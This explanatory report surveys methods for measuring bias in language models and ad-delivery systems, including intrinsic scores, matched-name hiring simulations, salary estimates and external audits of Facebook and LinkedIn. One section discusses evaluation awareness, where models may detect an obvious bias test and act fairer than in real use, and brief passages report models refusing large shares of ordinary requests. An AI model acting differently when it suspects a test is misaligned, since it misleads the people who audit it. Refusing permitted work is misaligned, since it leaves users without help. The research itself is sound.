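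Sivakumar and colleagues, who studied prompting instead of fine-tuning, found the highest correlations. Prompting adapts a model through written instructions, sometimes with a few examples, and leaves its weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. The researchers tested four models on the WinoBias sentences, which mention 40 occupations. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the sentence contained "he" than when it contained "she". They calculated this from the model's word probabilities and again from its answers to multiple-choice prompts. The correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.94 in every model. On questions from BBQ, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

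Each data point behind the figure of 0.94 is an occupation within one model, so the figure does not contradict the earlier results. It shows that if a model links carpenters with men in its word probabilities, it also tends to do so in its answers. This is unsurprising, since the researchers used the same sentences and formula for both. The figure does not show that the intrinsic score can identify the less biased of two models. Averaged over occupations, Llama 3 8B was the most biased of the four models by word probabilities, but the second least biased when the prompt contained a few examples.

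Two measures can also correlate highly but give different amounts of bias. For Llama 3 70B, word probabilities and prompting without examples ranked stereotypes in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.94, but the average bias was 22 percentage points by word probabilities and 10 points by prompting.

### What internal measures reveal after debiasing

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, debiased models on a task and then examined how their internal representations had changed. In one experiment, the language model RoBERTa turned a short biography into a list of numbers, and a small final layer used these numbers to predict the person's occupation.

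For each occupation, the researchers measured the gap between the shares of women and men whose occupation the model identified correctly. They correlated these gaps with the percentage of women in each occupation. In the original model the correlation was 0.76, so its errors closely followed the occupations' existing gender balance. When they trained a model on a smaller dataset with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, the correlation fell to 0.32.

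By that measure, the debiasing had worked. But the researchers also measured how easily a separate program could recover a person's gender from RoBERTa's internal numbers. This score, which they call compression, is higher when gender is easier to recover, and it had only fallen from 4.12 to 3.57. When they froze RoBERTa and trained a new final layer on the original, unbalanced data, the correlation rose back to 0.70, which showed that most of the improvement had been in the final layer.

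Removing names and gendered words from the training data had nearly the opposite effect. The correlation between the gaps and the share of women fell only to 0.70, but compression dropped to 1.70. The small improvement lasted with a new final layer, when the correlation was 0.71.

A company that reuses a "debiased" model for a second product could be misled by good results from the first. The bias can return when someone changes another part of the system, as it can when recruiters have been making up for a biased model. Here, the internal measure indicated this risk, but the task results did not.

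Compression was also a better predictor of task bias than the version of WEAT for newer models. In coreference resolution, it accounted for 82% of the variation in the performance gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, while the WEAT version accounted for 25%. On occupations, compression accounted for less of the variation in the total gap in correct predictions between men and women, at 5% before the researchers replaced the final layer and 45% afterwards. Orgad and colleagues suggest that compression may do better because they calculated it on the task's own data. They compared versions of the same model, so the result may not hold when comparing models from different companies.

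### Artificial tests and realistic tasks

An extrinsic test can also predict poorly if its task is artificial. Lum and colleagues compared artificial tests with their three writing tasks: bedtime stories, user profiles and exercises for English learners. They used three measures of bias. "Stereotype" is how closely the results match existing gender stereotypes about jobs, "neutrality" is the average distance from an equal split between men and women, and "skew" is the overall tilt towards men. If 90% of the carpenters and 10% of the nurses in a model's stories are male, skew is zero because the two cancel out, but neutrality is 0.8, where the ideal is zero.

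The researchers calculated each measure once on an artificial test and once on each writing task. Of three sizes of the Llama-2 model, the middle one was the least biased on all three artificial tests. It was the least biased in only two of the nine comparisons on writing tasks, whereas a random pick would be right in three on average. Results for four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM showed a similar lack of agreement between the artificial tests and the writing tasks.

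Bias results on the realistic tasks did not agree well with each other either, so a publisher of bedtime stories could learn little about bias in its stories from a good result on user profiles. Lum and colleagues conclude that each use needs its own evaluation.

In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion using more varied tasks. They ran eight models on 12 datasets from nine application areas, including medicine, law, recruitment and news summaries. Most of the tests measured how a model's performance differed between groups or changed when the researchers altered demographic details. They converted the results into fairness scores between 0 and 1, where higher is fairer. GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 on film recommendations and 0.10 on a set of mental health posts. Llama 8B scored 0.78 on human rights cases and 0.12 on messages about stress.

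Across the published scores for the eight models, results on BBQ, the question-answering benchmark, have a correlation of 0.88 with fairness in recruitment but −0.86 with fairness in the human rights cases. A buyer who used BBQ scores to choose a model for the human rights cases would therefore have tended to pick a less fair one.

The negative correlation comes largely from the three small Llama models, which had the lowest BBQ scores and the highest fairness scores on legal cases. They were also bad at the legal task, with accuracy scores (F1) of 12% to 25%, compared with 46% to 60% for the commercial models. A model that is usually wrong for everyone has little room to be wrong more often for one group, so it can get a high fairness score when the score is based on gaps in performance.

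### Strong associations with little effect on decisions

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, August 2026) tested whether models' associations with surnames affect their decisions. Some surnames in Chile are linked to the country's elite. Eight models each answered 1,032 prompts. In some prompts, the model saw only a surname and had to divide 100 points between possible levels of status, such as the prestige of the person's university. Like an intrinsic test, this procedure measures an association apart from any decision, but it uses the model's answers rather than its internals.

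In other prompts the model scored invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid. Each applicant appeared once with an elite surname and once with a common one, in otherwise identical applications.

The models gave elite surnames between 6 and 62 more high-status points than common ones, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of the eight models. Elite surnames also scored higher than rare surnames with no elite connection, so rarity alone does not explain the difference. Allowing some models to decline hid the association between surnames and status. GPT-5.4 Mini always declined to guess status from a surname when the prompt allowed it, but gave elite surnames 41 more points when it had to answer.

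The effects on decisions were tiny. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, at 62 points, but its scores for elite and common surnames differed by only 0.01 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.32. In five models the effect was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, the limit Abdullah X had set in advance for a negligible effect. None of the other three showed a clear and sizeable advantage for elite surnames.

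Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was 0.201. These models had useful evidence about each applicant and explicit weights for scoring it. When the prompts omitted the weights, no elite advantage survived correction for the number of comparisons. A model with much less information about an applicant might still rely on the surname.

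### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in what they compare and in how they adapt the models:

| Study | Each data point | Adaptation | Link between the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | An altered embedding | Training a task model on top | *r* from negative to moderately positive |
| Cao and colleagues | One of up to 19 models | Fine-tuning or text generation | *r* from −0.58 to 0.73 |
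| Orgad and colleagues | A debiased version of one model | Fine-tuning | *r*² from 0.00 to 0.85 for compression |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | An occupation within one model | Prompting | *r* of at least 0.94 for gender |
| Abdullah X | One of eight models | Prompting | *r* of 0.20 |

The adaptation method matters because fine-tuning changes a model's weights and exposes it to new data, which may contain different biases. Prompting leaves the weights alone, so it is less likely to disturb the original pattern, but a prompt can still override it. Sivakumar and colleagues added a sentence claiming that most people in a stereotyped occupation were of the gender opposite to the stereotype, such as "most flutists are men". The correlation for Llama 3 8B changed from 0.98 to −0.47. Even with stronger wording, the correlation for Falcon 40B fell only from 0.97 to 0.87. The effect of an employer's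 instructions could therefore depend heavily on the model.

Some low correlations result from comparing different kinds of bias. Cao and colleagues noticed that one intrinsic test used pleasant and unpleasant words, while several of the tasks measured toxicity. When they replaced the test's words with toxic and non-toxic ones, its correlation with bias in the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender but stayed at 0.41 for race.

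Random error in either test also makes a correlation look weaker than it is. The usual approximation is:

observed *r* ≈ true *r* × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a test's scores that reflects real differences between models. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.5 and their true correlation is 0.8, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.4. Bias tests can be very noisy. Cao and colleagues had GPT-2 complete the same five prompts at two settings for randomness, and the share of completions that a classifier rated negative rose from 4.6% at one setting to 15.6% at the other. In the tests by Mekky and colleagues, Llama 3B refused more than 6,200 prompts from the stress dataset, and the empty answers counted as low fairness, so the score mixes refusals with differences in how the model treats people.

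### The problem of too few models

With only a handful of models, even two perfectly reliable tests would give a very uncertain correlation. The standard way to calculate the uncertainty is to convert *r* into a number *z* whose error is roughly normal:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3)

For the surname study, *r* is 0.201 and *n* is 8, which gives a *z* of 0.204 with a standard error of 1/√5, or 0.447. The 95% interval for *z* is 0.204 ± 1.96 × 0.447, or −0.673 to 1.080, which converts to correlations of roughly −0.59 to 0.79. The data are therefore compatible with a strong positive link, no link or a fairly strong negative one. Abdullah X acknowledges that the estimate is imprecise.

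The result also depends on small choices. Leaving out GPT-5.4 Nano changes the correlation from 0.20 to −0.13, and expressing the decision effects in standard deviations instead of points changes it from 0.20 to −0.19. This instability is expected when most of the effects are close to zero, because the differences between models are then mostly noise. A separate analysis of 80 combinations of model and surname pair gave a correlation of 0.065. The 80 points come from the same eight models, so they are not independent, and the interval is much wider than it would be if they were.

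With eight models, a correlation has to be above about 0.71 or below about −0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 19 models, the threshold is about 0.46, and a correlation of 0.2 is significant only with almost 100 models. These figures understate what is needed, because they assume that models are independent, and many models come from the same company or share training data.

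Small samples can exaggerate a correlation as easily as hide one. The correlation of 0.88 between BBQ and recruitment has a 95% interval of about 0.46 to 0.98, and it is one of 66 possible correlations among the 12 datasets. If none of the datasets were related, about three correlations would still look significant by chance.

However, the finding that surnames barely affected most models' decisions does not depend on the number of models, because Abdullah X estimated the effect for each model separately, from 192 applicants who each appeared under both kinds of surname. An employer choosing a résumé tool can likewise test one model on its own hiring task with a few hundred matched applications, without knowing how well association scores predict decisions across models.

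## Simulated decisions with matched applicants

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them equivalent applications from invented applicants with different names and comparing the replies. Researchers now run the same kind of experiment with a language model in the employer's place. They can repeat it thousands of times at little cost, but the results conflict even on which groups the models favour.

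### Field experiments on employers

If employers call back more White applicants than Black ones, the applicants' qualifications might explain the difference. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, ruled this out by answering job adverts in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés. They gave each résumé a White-sounding or African American-sounding name at random, so the two groups of résumés were equally good on average.

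Résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks for interviews than those with African American names. *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that applicants with White names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while applicants with African American names had to send about 15. The impact ratio is therefore (1/15) / (1/10), or 0.67. Improving a résumé also helped applicants with White names more.

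For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US employers. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so a company one standard deviation above the average had a gap of about 4 points and a company one below it had almost none. The average gap between men and women was not statistically significant, but its standard deviation was 2.7 points, because some companies favoured men and others women.

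These experiments measure what real employers do, although they end at the first reply, since an invented applicant cannot attend an interview.

### Counting the pairs that change

Researchers can give a language model the same résumé under different names, each in a separate conversation, and compare its decisions. A human recruiter who saw both résumés would notice that they were identical except for the name.

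In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real US adverts for entry-level jobs, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The researchers told 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to giving each applicant a phone interview.

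The racial gap is the callback rate for White names minus the rate for Black names. Only pairs with two different answers affect it. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the White-named applicant got a "yes", *c* is the number in which only the Black-named applicant did, and *n* is the number of all pairs, then:

gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443:

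gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points

In the other 22,628 pairs, both applicants got the same answer.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such an uneven split. If race made no difference, each of the 1,396 pairs with different answers would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would favour each side. The test statistic is:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

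If there were no difference, the test would give a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 186 is very strong evidence of one. The test treats the pairs as independent, but every four pairs share an advert. To allow for this, Gao and colleagues also recalculated the gap on 2,000 random resamples of whole adverts, which gave a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

The gap is almost the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues report for human employers, though Gao and colleagues give that figure as 1.6. But a gap in percentage points is hard to interpret without the callback rate. GPT-3.5-turbo returned "yes" for 91% of applicants, so its impact ratio was about 0.98, much closer to parity than the 0.67 in Boston and Chicago. The gap is larger relative to the rejection rates, which were roughly 10% for Black-named applicants and 8% for White-named ones.

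### The gap in newer models

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White names. The table shows its results alongside those of five newer models. Positive gaps favour White or male names, and negative gaps favour Black or female names.

| Model | Only White name called back | Only Black name called back | Racial gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
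| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant racial gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models. Ten of the 12 newer models in the gender test favoured women.

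Most of these gaps are small, but Claude 3 Haiku called back only a quarter of applicants. With a gender gap of 5.80 points, that works out to callback rates of about 28% for women and 22% for men, an impact ratio of 0.79, which is just below the four-fifths threshold.

Many decisions can also change even when the gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 7.4% of pairs, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo, but the changes almost cancelled out. Some may be random, because models sometimes answer an identical prompt differently even at their least random setting. Others may be reactions to particular names, which would matter to people with those names.

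Gao and colleagues suggest that developers caused the reversal through alignment, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. The experiment cannot confirm this, and one model is weak evidence about all the models released in 2023. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had already found that Claude 2 favoured women and non-White people and disfavoured people over 60 across a range of hypothetical decisions. The racial effect was larger when the prompt stated a person's race than when the model had to infer it from a name.

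In that early test, Tamkin and colleagues intended "yes" to be the good outcome in every scenario. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out two exceptions among the 70 scenarios, including one about whether to suspend someone's account permanently. A model that said "yes" more often for one group in those scenarios would have harmed that group while appearing to favour it.

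Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used the résumés and interview recordings of 801 people who had applied to teach in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and had eight language models score the versions from 1 to 5. The models generally gave moderately higher scores to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to White ones.

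One of the eight models was a version of GPT-3.5, so the same model family favoured White applicants for entry-level jobs but gave them lower scores for teaching jobs. The year of release therefore cannot fully explain the difference.

### Salary estimates that favour men

A model that recommends women for callbacks more often may still recommend paying them less. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 anonymised résumés. They made twelve versions of each résumé, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and kept work history, education and skills identical. Each model was prompted to assess every version both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior HR expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions,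 by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

But the versions differed in more than their names. In one pair, Mrs. Emily Walker was an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while Mr. Ryan Allen was a "technical" professional and a "technical lead". People often describe women and men in these ways, but an employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more.

To separate the effect of the name from that of the wording, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and also paired male names with the female-coded wording and female names with the male-coded wording. "Name" here includes the title and pronouns. The table shows how much each change raised the salary estimates from four models acting as ordinary recruiters.

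| Model | Male name | Male-coded wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

The wording raised every model's estimates in both roles. A male name raised them for three of the four models in the ordinary recruiter role, but only for Llama in the senior HR expert role. Where the name had a detectable effect, it accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap.

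These results are compatible with the callback results. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women by 2.12 points, while a male name alone raised a DeepSeek model's salary estimate here by 1.47%. A callback decision is a judgement about the applicant, whereas a salary estimate may partly be a forecast of what the applicant will earn, and men earn more on average. An employer who based pay offers on such forecasts would keep the pay gap going.

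### Rating, ranking and sharing money

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested whether the format of an experiment can change its result. Fourteen models judged requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, in which the claimants' names indicated race and gender. In three separate tasks, the models rated a single request from 1 to 5, ranked several requests by priority, and divided $10,000 among several claimants.

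When the models rated requests one at a time, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. When they ranked requests together, Asian claimants came an average of 0.067 places behind White claimants, or about one place in every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants were 0.044 places behind, though the interval just included zero, and there was no clear difference for Black claimants. The models therefore favoured Asian claimants when rating requests but disadvantaged them when ranking, though both effects were tiny.

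The reversal has two possible causes, because in the ranking task models ordered claimants instead of scoring them and also saw several claimants at once instead of one. Having models rate several claimants in the same prompt could separate the two causes.

Lukk proposes that earlier studies disagreed because their formats differed. In an experiment by Nghiem and colleagues, for example, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred female names when choosing among several candidates but assigned women lower salaries when judging candidates singly. Format can be only part of the explanation, though, because results also differed among four studies on Lukk's list in which models rated people one at a time. Gaebler and colleagues found that women and minorities got higher ratings, and the other three studies found that they got lower ones. Differences in the prompts, names and applications presumably matter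 too.

An employer's test should copy the format of the real decision. If a recruiter asks a model for the best five of 50 applicants, a test that scores them one at a time could get even the direction of the bias wrong.

### Models that may recognise a test

Lukk ran the money-sharing task in two ways. In the transparent version, the requests in a prompt were identical except for the names. In the disguised version, each claimant had different circumstances, and Lukk rotated the names among the circumstances across many prompts. The rotation let Lukk estimate the effect of a name without any single prompt looking like a test of bias.

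The typical model divided the money equally in every transparent prompt about race, but in only 2% of the disguised ones. The average racial gap was $36 in the transparent prompts and $121 in the disguised ones. For gender, the gaps were $25 and $102. With four claimants, an equal share is $2,500, so a $121 gap is about 5% of a share.

One possible reason is evaluation awareness, in which a model detects signs of a test and behaves differently than it would in ordinary use. Four requests that are identical except for the names Emily, Lakisha, Mei and Carmen would be a strong sign. If this is the reason, an employer that relies on such a test will underestimate the bias in its system.

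Lukk considers two other explanations. Developers may have trained the models on similar bias tests, so the models learned the expected answer without working out the purpose of the question. Or the models may have divided the money equally because that is the right thing to do when requests differ only in a name. Lukk notes that this principle should apply just as much when the comparison is harder to see.

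When otherwise identical requests gave different reasons for the hardship, such as a layoff or shifts missed because of drinking, the typical model divided the money equally only 3% of the time, so equal division was not simply a habit. But models may consider the reason for someone's hardship relevant and the name irrelevant, so this comparison does not prove that they recognised a test.

The rise from $36 to $121 may also be partly noise. These figures average the size of each model's gap and ignore its direction, so random variation pushes them above zero even without bias. This variation is probably greater when the claimants' circumstances differ, because the models then give them different amounts anyway.

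Most hiring experiments show the model one applicant at a time, which hides the comparison between matched applicants. This reduces the risk of evaluation awareness but doesn't remove it, because the application may still look artificial or have a name that is common in published bias tests.

### Adding realistic details

A simple prompt can fail to reveal a model's bias even when nothing in particular suggests that it is a test. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with plain hiring prompts that told models not to discriminate, and the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. They then kept the instructions against bias but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points.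 GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

The racial gaps all favoured Black applicants, and the gender gaps favoured women. The researchers suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same when they removed those statements. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding got rid of the racial gap, but it returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

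Changing the details of a prompt does not always change the results much. When Gaebler and colleagues replaced every mention of the racially diverse Texas school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, GPT-3.5 produced similar gaps. In the experiment on Chilean surnames, the names had almost no effect on models with explicit scoring weights. An employer therefore cannot predict from someone else's prompt whether its own will produce a gap.

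Instructions to ignore group membership are similarly unreliable. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each with twelve male and twelve female names. Résumés with female names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models in Japanese to disregard name and gender made little difference, while removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gap. But the name-removal software conflicted with GPT-4o's safety filter, and GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests.

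Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the model's internal numbers. They compared the averages for applications with White and Black names, and again for male and female names, to find the direction in which each pair differed. If **v** is the model's internal list of numbers at some point in an application, **u** is one of these directions (with length 1) and *m* is the midpoint between the two groups along it, the correction is:

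**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *m*) **u**

The method moves every applicant to the same neutral position along that direction and leaves the rest of **v** unchanged. It reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting tested. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An employer could use the method only with a model whose internals it can edit, which rules out most commercial services.

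### Decisions by agents

Developers increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and can use other software. Each additional step might worsen a small bias in the model. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 7,909 decisions by four models on hiring, loans and medical triage. Each invented profile had a name associated with White, Black or Hispanic men or women. In the simplest condition, the model decided immediately. In others, it reasoned step by step, simulated a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or could ask for more information.

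The differences between groups did not grow steadily across these conditions. The researchers found a consistent difference in only four of 34 combinations of model, task and condition, all in hiring. Applicants with white men's names scored lowest in all four, between 1.44 and 2.67 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale. An earlier draft reported a substantial disparity, which turned out to be a statistical artefact.

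In one of the four, Claude Sonnet advanced 50% of the profiles with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, an impact ratio of 0.77. The result came from only 24 invented profiles, so it is a reason to run a larger test but is weak evidence of how an employer's system would perform.

The experiment also involved less action than its title suggests. Each decision was a single response from a model, which could request more information but never received any. A real agent might search for an applicant online and find photographs or social media posts that reveal the person's race, and this design cannot measure how the agent would respond.

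### What changing a name can establish

A matched-pair test identifies the effect of one cue in one set-up. If *D*(*x*, *name*, *s*) is the decision on application *x* with a given name in set-up *s*, the test estimates:

effect = average over *x* of [*D*(*x*, White name, *s*) − *D*(*x*, Black name, *s*)]

The measured effect may change with the model, the prompt, the job, the kind of answer requested, or the collection of applications. Conflicting results can therefore all be correct.

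The cue may also signal more than one trait, as when a name suggests both race and class. When Morla and colleagues checked how models interpreted the names they used, perceived social class closely tracked race. In that case, a gap shows that the model treats people differently because of their names, but not which association is responsible.

A zero effect also does not show that race has no influence. If an employer deletes names before the model reads the applications, swapping the names cannot change the result, so the system passes the test automatically. But Gaebler and colleagues could predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately after removing names, pronouns, colleges and other obvious clues. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured applicants who belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college over otherwise identical applicants.

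Real applicants also differ in experience and education, and a model may weigh these in a way that disadvantages one group. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) scored about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs with the names masked. For eight of nine general-purpose models, the lowest impact ratio between racial groups was below 0.8. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a competing hiring model that did better in the same test. The gaps may also partly reflect differences in qualifications. A name swap could not have detected these gaps, because it holds qualifications fixed and tests only for disparate treatment.

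An employer can test its own system more directly by sending matched applications through the whole screening process. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, describes a way to do this for software that ranks applicants. The researchers change a cue in an application and check whether the applicant's score, rank or place on the shortlist changes. In their demonstration with 100 invented candidates, the changes in scores and shortlists stayed within the limits they had set, but the changes in rank were borderline.

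None of these simulations includes a recruiter who could overrule the model. A recruiter may correct a biased recommendation, but might not notice the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the cue to race or gender changed, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

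## Tests of live services from outside

A simulated hiring decision shows how a model responds to a researcher's prompt, but a company may add its own instructions, filters and cut-offs. Outside testers avoid guessing at these by using the live service as a customer would and comparing the results for different groups. Researchers call this a black-box test because the tester sees only the service's inputs and outputs.

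If the service sells predictions, such as transcripts or guesses about a face, the tester can submit recordings or photographs of people from known groups and count the errors for each group. If the service adapts to its users, the tester can open accounts that differ in one detail. In 2015 Datta and colleagues varied the gender of Google accounts and found that accounts listed as female received fewer adverts for high-paying jobs. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann point out in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) that this experiment could not separate the effect of Google's algorithm from other causes, such as competition between advertisers. They add that most platforms forbid test accounts.

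A third option is to buy adverts. Platforms give every advertiser a report on who saw its adverts, so a researcher needs no special permission to study the platform's choices.

### How Facebook chose who saw a job advert

Advertisers choose a target audience, but the platform decides which members of it see the advert. Facebook holds an auction each time it has a slot to fill, and the highest bid does not always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for ranking the adverts:

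total value = bid × estimated action rate + advert quality

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely a user is to click or take another action the advertiser wants. If Facebook predicts that men are twice as likely as women to click on an advert for lumber jobs, the first term is twice as large for men. More men will then see the advert, even if the employer didn't specify a sex.

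*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect by running different job adverts at the same time with identical targeting. Facebook reported the sex of the people who saw each advert but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from location. They used North Carolina's voter records to build and upload an audience of white voters from one set of regions and an equal number of Black voters from another. They could then count a view in Raleigh as one by a white voter and a view in Charlotte as one by a Black voter. They also built an audience with the regions swapped, to check that they were not mistaking a regional difference for a racial one. About 10% of the people reached were outside both sets of regions, so the researchers could not infer their race.

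In the most extreme cases, the audience for lumber job ads was 90% male and 72% white, the audience for supermarket cashier job ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi job ads was 75% Black.

Part of the skew came from the market. The same advert reached an audience over 55% male on a very low budget and under 45% male on a high one, which fits the theory that women cost more to reach. Another part came from Facebook's predictions. The researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank square while software could still read the image. Facebook still delivered them to different audiences. Users could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook was probably classifying the images automatically.

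### Separating qualifications from the platform's choices

Facebook could reply that more men than women are qualified for lumber work, and US law allows employers to prefer people with qualifications that a job really requires. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann designed their 2021 study to test this defence:

1. They chose pairs of real vacancies with similar requirements at employers whose workforces differ. Domino's and Instacart both wanted delivery drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers were male and more than half of Instacart's were female.
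2. They wrote adverts with gender-neutral text and images and targeted roughly equal numbers of men and women.
3. They ran both adverts in a pair at the same time and to the same audience. Anything else that affects delivery, such as who was online that day, should then have affected both equally.
4. They compared the share of women among the people who saw each advert.

Facebook reports gender directly, but LinkedIn reports only the county, so the researchers uploaded lists of men from half of North Carolina's counties and women from the other half.

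To check whether chance could explain a difference, they used a *z*-test. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of women for the two adverts, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of views and *s* is the share of women in both combined, then:

*Z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

In one LinkedIn audience, women accounted for 233 of 474 views of the Domino's advert (49.2%) and 232 of 426 views of the Instacart advert (54.5%). The difference is not significant at the 5% level, because *Z* is −1.59 and its absolute value would have to exceed 1.96.

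The researchers tested three pairs of jobs on three audiences each:

| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's | Instacart |
| Software engineer | Nvidia | Netflix |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (car dealer) | Reeds Jewelers |

On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant skew in the same direction as the existing workforces. On LinkedIn, only one of nine showed a significant skew, which was barely above the threshold and, the researchers report, opposite to the direction they expected. Nine tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

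The Facebook result is strong evidence that qualifications did not cause the skew, but the LinkedIn result is weaker evidence that its system was neutral. In the driver example, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 12 percentage points, so the test could have missed a fairly large skew. LinkedIn also hid the location of small groups of viewers, which removed between 31% and 44% of views in the audience for which the researchers published a breakdown.

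Employers can ask Facebook to show an advert to people likely to apply or to as many people as possible. The second setting reduced the gaps, but Facebook's system still produced a significant skew in at least two of the three audiences for each job.

### Testing Meta's repair

In 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, settled a discrimination case with the US Justice Department by agreeing to change how it delivers housing adverts. Its new system compares the people who see an advert with the people who could have seen it, and adjusts bids to make the two groups more similar. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts.

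Imana and colleagues (2025) tested the repair with 36 pairs of adverts. Each pair was two copies of an advert for something like golf or a hair product, with only one labelled as housing to switch the system on. They measured the share of views that would have to move between groups to match the target. If an advert goes 40% to men and 60% to women when the target is 50% each, that share is 10%.

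Without the system, the racial gap was above 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The researchers could not see Meta's target, so they estimated it from the average audience of the adverts with the system on, which makes those adverts look closer to the target. But golf and hair adverts normally reach very different people, so the smaller gap is still good evidence that the system brought their audiences together.

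The voluntary extension had a much smaller effect. In a smaller test, a hair-product advert reached an audience that was 60–65% Black without a label, 43–44% Black when labelled as housing, and 55–60% Black when labelled as a job or credit advert. The test used only one advert and three audiences, so other job adverts might give different results.

With the system on, adverts across all the pairs reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the advert less. The settlement counts views instead of people, so an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal.

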